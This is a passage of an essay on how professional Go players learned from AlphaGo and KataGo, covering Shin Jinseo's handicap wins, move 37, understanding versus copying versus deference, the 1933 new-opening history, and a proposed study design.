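*'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that after the second game, Shin was the first professional to have beaten KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but the American amateur had already beaten it many times by exploiting its weakness.

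The result suggests that the gap between the best human and KataGo is smaller under these conditions than many people had assumed. Morse says that another strong program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, with a minute per move for each side. Shin would win at least two games out of three about 3% of the time if his chance in each game were 10%, half the time if it were 50%, and about 84% of the time if it were 75%. The match therefore suggests that 10% is too low for Shin with five hours to think, but it is weak evidence about whether he or KataGo was the favourite.

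Shin's handicap games don't show that he could beat KataGo without the handicap. Morse doesn't believe an even game would be close, although he points out that the 7 points Shin lost in the third game are close to a normal komi. A player with an 18-point lead can simplify at every opportunity, but in an even game he would have to gain points somewhere, which is rarely possible against KataGo.

Morse's account of how Shin won is also a reason not to use the match to dismiss KataGo's evaluation of an opening. In his view, Shin was better than KataGo at reading, which means calculating a sequence move by move, in all three games. KataGo's advantage was in judging the resulting positions. A human may read two lines to the end and still be unable to tell whether he is ahead by 7 points in one and 9 in the other. That would also explain why professionals avoid fighting a program even if they can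 calculate as well as it does, since they may see the same outcomes and choose the wrong one.

### Why this matters little for move 37

Wu likewise says that programs are strongest when many plausible moves differ only slightly and no sharp tactics decide the outcome, and weakest when a long sequence has to be exactly right. He knows of professionals occasionally outcalculating the top programs, but not of anyone outplaying them by better judging small, long-term advantages.

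Move 37 was played in the kind of position where programs are strongest. The board had only 36 stones on it, none of the groups was the rare looping kind that KataGo misjudges, and White had no long forced refutation of the shoulder hit that a program might miss by not searching deeply enough. Lee's wedge in the fourth game, by contrast, was a sharp tactical move, so programs could evaluate it differently or miss the correct reply.

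Morse believes that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than one full stone, or about 14 points, over a whole game. Spread over 120 moves, 14 points averages a little more than a tenth of a point per move, though an occasional error could be much larger. He bases his estimate partly on how narrowly the top programs beat one another, but the margins would also be narrow if the programs all made the same mistakes. Still, anyone who argues that move 37 was a serious mistake has to suppose that AlphaGo's search, the KataGo of 2019 and a much later KataGo network all overrated it by several points.

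KataGo uses methods that DeepMind developed, so the programs are not fully independent and could conceivably all overvalue stones facing the centre. Professionals have had years to look for such a bias, and exploiting one would help them win, but they still play many of the programs' recommended openings against each other.

KataGo is much less reliable for ranking move 37 against its close alternatives. With a different network or a longer search, it might rank P10 first, or make the other exchange beforehand, with its estimate changing by no more than a fraction of a point. Such differences are too small to establish whether AlphaGo chose the best move on the board.

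## Understanding, imitation and authority

KataGo's evaluations help to settle whether a move was good, but not why a professional came to accept it.

A professional who starts playing the early 3-3 invasion may understand why it works, may be copying players who win with it, or may trust a program that rates it highly. His games look the same in each case, and the reasons can be told apart only by what would make him stop. If he understands the invasion, he will leave it out in positions where the reason for it doesn't hold. If he is copying, he will drop it when the winners do, and if he is deferring to the program, he will drop it when a newer version rates it lower.

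### Reasons that work in other positions

Some of what players learned from the programs applies well beyond the positions where they first saw it. Nate Morse, the American teacher whom Lantz interviewed, says the real lesson was that a player can break off any pattern partway through if the rest of the board warrants it, though people had expected to copy the programs' new patterns.

In an invented example, the next move in a corner sequence is worth 10 points and the largest move elsewhere is worth 14. A player who understands why programs leave corners early compares the two values and plays elsewhere. When the largest move elsewhere is later worth only 6, he returns to finish the sequence. A player who has memorised the full sequence would finish it both times, and one who has learned only that programs leave early would leave it both times. Real positions are harder to judge because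 some corner moves make a threat so serious that the opponent has to answer, which leaves the player free to move elsewhere next. But the comparison works for any joseki, including AlphaGo's shortened 3-3 invasion, and a player who understands it can look for other cases without a program.

Morse describes a more advanced use of the same idea. A player starts standard sequences in several corners, stops early in each, and sees which standard replies his opponent chooses. He then continues wherever those replies fit badly together. The opponent may play correctly in every corner and still end up with a poor position.

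Morse also tests his understanding by predicting how a change will affect KataGo's score estimate and then checking. If he expects the estimate to rise by half a point and it drops by three instead, he tries to work out why and revises his theory. This is much better practice than looking up the recommended move, because he has to commit to a prediction first. Morse isn't a professional and says he doesn't know in detail how the top players study, but his impression is that they now rely more on general opening principles and less on long memorised sequences.

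Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) describes Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, rearranging stones on the screen around the program's suggested move to work out what it is for. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says, though he doesn't mention how often he finds the reason.

Some evidence suggests that professionals have changed more than the openings they memorise. Cerioli and colleagues found that they now leave more of the board unresolved well past the opening. A habit of jumping around the board does not alone explain this, since they play slightly closer to the previous move than players did before 2016 and touch enemy stones more often. This is consistent with players having learned to tolerate unsettled positions. But memorised openings could have a similar effect if they leave the board more unsettled at move 50, and the trend began before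 AlphaGo.

### Moves that resist explanation

Move 37 is much less suited to this kind of understanding. David Wu doubts that anyone can usefully explain it in words, because it depended on judgement rather than calculation. An explanation might satisfy people's curiosity without helping them find such a move. He thinks that if today's professionals have a better feel for these positions, they got it mostly from practising with the programs and playing each other, not from reasons they could state.

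Fan Hui's later commentary on the move, written with access to AlphaGo's data, supports Wu. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes a sentence from it, "This goes beyond my understanding." Fan also recalls an old Chinese saying that beginners play the corners, average players the sides, and masters control the centre. By this account, modern professionals had drifted towards the corners and sides. That may be true, but the saying also fits many bad moves in the centre, and it can't be used to decide when P10 is better than P7.

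Fan also found in the data that AlphaGo had not been considering move 37 a few moves before playing it. This casts doubt on Anders Kierulf's explanation that the shoulder hit completed a plan begun with the odd moves at 13 and 15. The stones may well have worked together, as Fan thought, but AlphaGo doesn't seem to have played the early ones to prepare for move 37. Anyone who took the plan as the game's lesson would have learned something AlphaGo probably didn't do.

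Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, who is himself a professional, point out that players have always found it hard to put their knowledge into words, and often say only that a move felt right. It would therefore be unfair to demand a full explanation only of the new moves. A player may learn to recognise where a fifth-line shoulder hit works and where it fails without being able to say how he knows, and this is more than copying, even if it is less than full understanding.

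Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also explain why players often learn little from a program's numbers. The numbers are most useful when a player could have thought of the idea himself but missed one key move later in the sequence, because the rest makes sense once he sees that move. More often, the program's choice rests on its evaluation of the whole board, and the player can't work out what he missed from a win rate that is two points higher.

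A strong player may also lose every practice game without making a mistake he could learn to avoid, because his moves are all good but the program's are each slightly better for reasons spread across the board. The two authors add that top players miss the sense of dialogue they get from a human opponent, when each player is trying to carry out a plan and upset the other's. Looking back on the match, Lee Sedol similarly said that AlphaGo had none of the rhythm that Go players expect in a game, according to Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*.

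### Copying what wins

Professionals have good reasons to copy. A player with a tournament next week needs a playable answer to the early invasion, and he can use one long before he can explain it. Players also copied moves before strong programs existed. Beheim cites his own earlier research, which found that Go players favor popular moves partly because of their popularity, even after accounting for how well the moves perform and what each player chose in the past.

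According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a player who copies well memorises long sequences that are fair in a corner and learns which of them suits which whole-board position. He can't lose points by misjudging while he completes a sequence from memory. But an opponent can leave the sequence at any moment, and the player may not know how to respond. Shin Jinseo's preparation of the Flying Knife sequence for his second game against KataGo shows how far the method can go, although Morse says other professionals still make plenty of errors in it after years of study.

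Some professionals say they follow the programs. Shin told the interviewer that his game had changed a lot because he had to follow the program's directions to some extent. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that his moves matched a program's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. These figures don't distinguish copying from understanding, because a player who understood the programs perfectly would match them even more often. Lee Sedol has compared learning Go from AI to looking at the answer sheet.

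The main statistical argument that professionals are copying the programs rather than understanding them is that they improved mostly in the opening, where they can prepare. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, a study of 749,190 professional moves, found the largest gains early in the game, along with closer agreement with the program's suggestions. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, tuesdaybornwhale, a tournament player, takes such results as a sign of memorisation. He says he makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 in a typical game, and that these matter much less than the later ones. He argues that if professionals had understood the programs' ideas, they should also play better after move 60, and he sees no sign that they do.

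In their 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation by looking at moves played after a player had left the likely memorised line. Those moves had also improved. tuesdaybornwhale isn't convinced, with good reason, because a player who leaves a known line in one corner can still play a memorised sequence in another.

His own argument has a gap too, because understanding could also produce gains that stop at about move 60. The opening has more of the quiet positions that programs evaluate best, and learning when to leave a joseki won't help a player read out a fight at move 120. The early gains show that professionals learned something about the opening, but don't clearly show how they learned it.

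The same study of 749,190 moves found that young players improved more than older ones. They may have had fewer habits to give up, spent longer at the computer, or been more willing to follow the program's suggestions. Each of these would produce the same result, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

Players' own accounts of whether they understand a move can be unreliable. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, an essay by a Go teacher, describes students at an online school who consulted programs during practice games. The students felt that they were still making their own artistic choices and learning, but the teacher thinks they were mostly just agreeing with the program. A reader of the essay compares this to mathematics, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one. These students were amateurs, and some were cheating, so they don't represent professionals.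 But a professional may also find a move obvious once a program has shown it to him, and mistake this for understanding.

### Taking a stronger player's word

A player can also accept a move he has never seen win, or give up one that has been winning, because of a stronger player's judgment. This is often sensible, since the stronger player is more likely to be right and the weaker one may be unable to work out why.

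Amateurs often defer in this way. One longtime player writes that whole variations have vanished from games at his level since AlphaGo, though playing them wouldn't lose anyone the game. Players dropped them because they had been told the moves were bad, and they weren't strong enough to follow the details.

*Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (2018) reports that the Japanese program DeepZenGo won all seven games it played without a handicap against three professionals, including the 9-dan Chun-Hsun Chou. In comments collected later, one participant says he used to advise computer Go programs and now they advise him. Another comment is that AI overturns what people have learned and taught, though seven defeats are not enough to show this.

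Professionals were deferring to other players before they began deferring to programs. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised White's eighth move in one opening, a stone at K16 in the middle of the top side. Beheim reports that the move had been growing more popular since the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. Shortly after Go Seigen's criticism, it vanished from professional play.

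K16 had respectable results, so they can't explain why players dropped it. But that doesn't prove that players blindly obeyed Go. He had compared the move with other choices, and professionals may have studied his alternatives and agreed. Fashion may also have been about to change anyway. Still, many professionals had been choosing the move freely, and its disappearance soon after Go criticized it is hard to explain unless his reputation had some influence. He was then in his eighties and no longer had to prove his opinion in games.

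### The openings of 1933

In the autumn of 1933, Go Seigen, then 19, and his friend Kitani Minoru, 24, began playing openings that broke with accepted practice. Professionals at the time usually started a corner on an asymmetrical point such as the 3-4. Go and Kitani used the 4-4 and 3-3 points, and sometimes tengen, the centre of the board. The new style became known as shinfuseki, or "new opening". Go won the autumn ranking tournament undefeated, and Kitani won six games and lost one.

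Honinbo Shusai, the highest authority in the game, opposed the new openings. He held the title of Meijin, which recognised him as the best player of the age, and he complained that the modern era was infatuated with novelty. From October 1933 to January 1934 he played Go Seigen in a celebrated newspaper game. Go Seigen opened on the 3-3 point, the 4-4 point and tengen, and Shusai won by two points. The result was poor evidence against the opening, not least because Shusai could suspend play whenever he liked and think for days. One of his pupils may also have found his best move, move 160.

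The new openings spread during the spring of 1934, which suggests that professionals did not simply follow authority. Rapley (2025), in *Shinfuseki*, suggests that innovation could come from below in Go perhaps because games have winners and losers, which gives players a more objective measure than there is in, for example, the tea ceremony.

A magazine surveyed the top players in March 1934, and their answers were more careful than much of what people said about AlphaGo. Almost all of them stressed that it was too early to tell whether the new style was better. Many added that Kitani's and Go's winning records might reflect the players' strength rather than the merit of their openings. Commentators on Master's 60 wins could have drawn the same distinction, but it was harder to maintain when no human player could win a game.

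In 1930 Kubomatsu Katsukiyo, an early teacher of Kitani's, published a series of articles on tengen. He concluded that players avoided it less because of any clear flaw than because it led to endless variations that nobody had studied. Rapley found no record of him playing it at that time. Early in 1934, after Go and Kitani had caused their sensation, he tried it in a radio game, and he then used it in every game he played as Black in the spring tournament. He seems to have needed other people's example, as well as his own analysis, before he would risk it.

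The published reasons also came late. The book that made the new style famous appeared in January 1934, credited to Kitani, Go and the journalist Yasunaga Hajime, though Yasunaga apparently wrote most of it. It argued that the old corner points were unbalanced and that symmetrical ones helped all the stones work together. Two of Shusai's pupils later published a reply in which they analysed the board in much the same way but reached the opposite conclusion. Later writers decided that the style had been about speed and the centre, although Go told an interviewer that it "doesn't stress the middle".

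Players therefore adopted the openings while disagreeing about what they were for. Over the following decades they kept the 4-4 point, and to a lesser extent the 3-3, and largely gave up tengen and the more extreme experiments. Kitani himself went back to the 3-4 point for his first two moves against Shusai in 1938. Professionals sorted the good ideas from the bad without agreeing on an explanation, but it took years of games against opponents they could beat.

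### Disagreeing with the programs

Tengen is another move that some leading players prized and that programs have pushed further out of favour. AI Sensei's *Honinbo Shusai (9p) vs. Go Seigen (5p) 2020-06-16* (2020) notes that it has become much less popular in the age of AI analysis because it lets the opponent take an extra corner or attack first. A player can understand that objection without seeing a win rate. It doesn't quite prove that Go Seigen was wrong to play tengen in 1933, though. Games then usually had no komi, so Black could give up a few points in the opening and still be ahead, an advantage that a modern program leaves out if it assumes today's komi.

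Shin Jinseo knows KataGo well enough to dispute some of its recommendations, but most players do not. Morse complains that weaker players are now far too confident that a move is right if KataGo agrees with it. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen likewise call copying without understanding "probably just a newer version of dogmatic thinking".

Other sceptics accept the programs' evaluations but doubt that they matter much in games between people. Wu thinks small opening advantages matter a lot between top programs but much less between humans, who make bigger mistakes later in the game. He suspects professionals gained more from quick, consistent feedback on their errors than from any new strategy. Professionals' win rates at different levels of komi also suggest that small advantages matter less between humans.

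A professional may do well to choose a move that the program rates slightly lower. If it gives up half a point but takes the opponent out of a memorised sequence, the opponent may lose several points working out his own replies. Morse says that top players no longer apply most of what they learn from AI when they play each other. That is probably too sweeping, given how common the new corner sequences became, but it would make sense for the finer distinctions between moves.

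### How to tell the explanations apart

Interviews with a few famous players can't show how common each motive is, and most game records fit more than one. The comparison with Korean professionals in the army, made by Shin and colleagues, showed that access to programs improved play, but the players who had access could have understood, copied or deferred. Better evidence would come from situations in which the three lead to different choices:

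| Situation | A player who understands | A player who copies | A player who defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar position where the reason for the move applies | Finds the move | Often misses it | Often misses it without a program |
| A similar-looking position where the reason fails | Rejects the move | Tends to play it | Tends to play it if the program liked it elsewhere |
| Leading players abandon a move the program still rates highly | Keeps playing it where it works | Drops it | Keeps playing it |
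| Researchers show him a false evaluation that calls a good move bad | Questions the evaluation | Keeps playing it if winners do | Drops it |

The unfamiliar positions should differ from known games in every corner, so that a player can't recall a sequence for part of the board. The best move should be several points better than any alternative, because KataGo isn't reliable enough for researchers to mark an answer wrong over a fraction of a point. A strong professional might find some of the moves without having studied the idea, so researchers would have to test each player both before and after studying it.

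Chess researchers have tried something similar. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts in a chess program that people might not have, and for ways to teach people those concepts. A Go version could show professionals several fifth-line shoulder hits that KataGo favours and several that it rejects, then give them new positions without the program. They should choose a move before explaining it, and the choice and explanation should be marked separately. Someone who chose well but explained badly would have the kind of trained judgement Wu describes, which marking only the explanations would miss.
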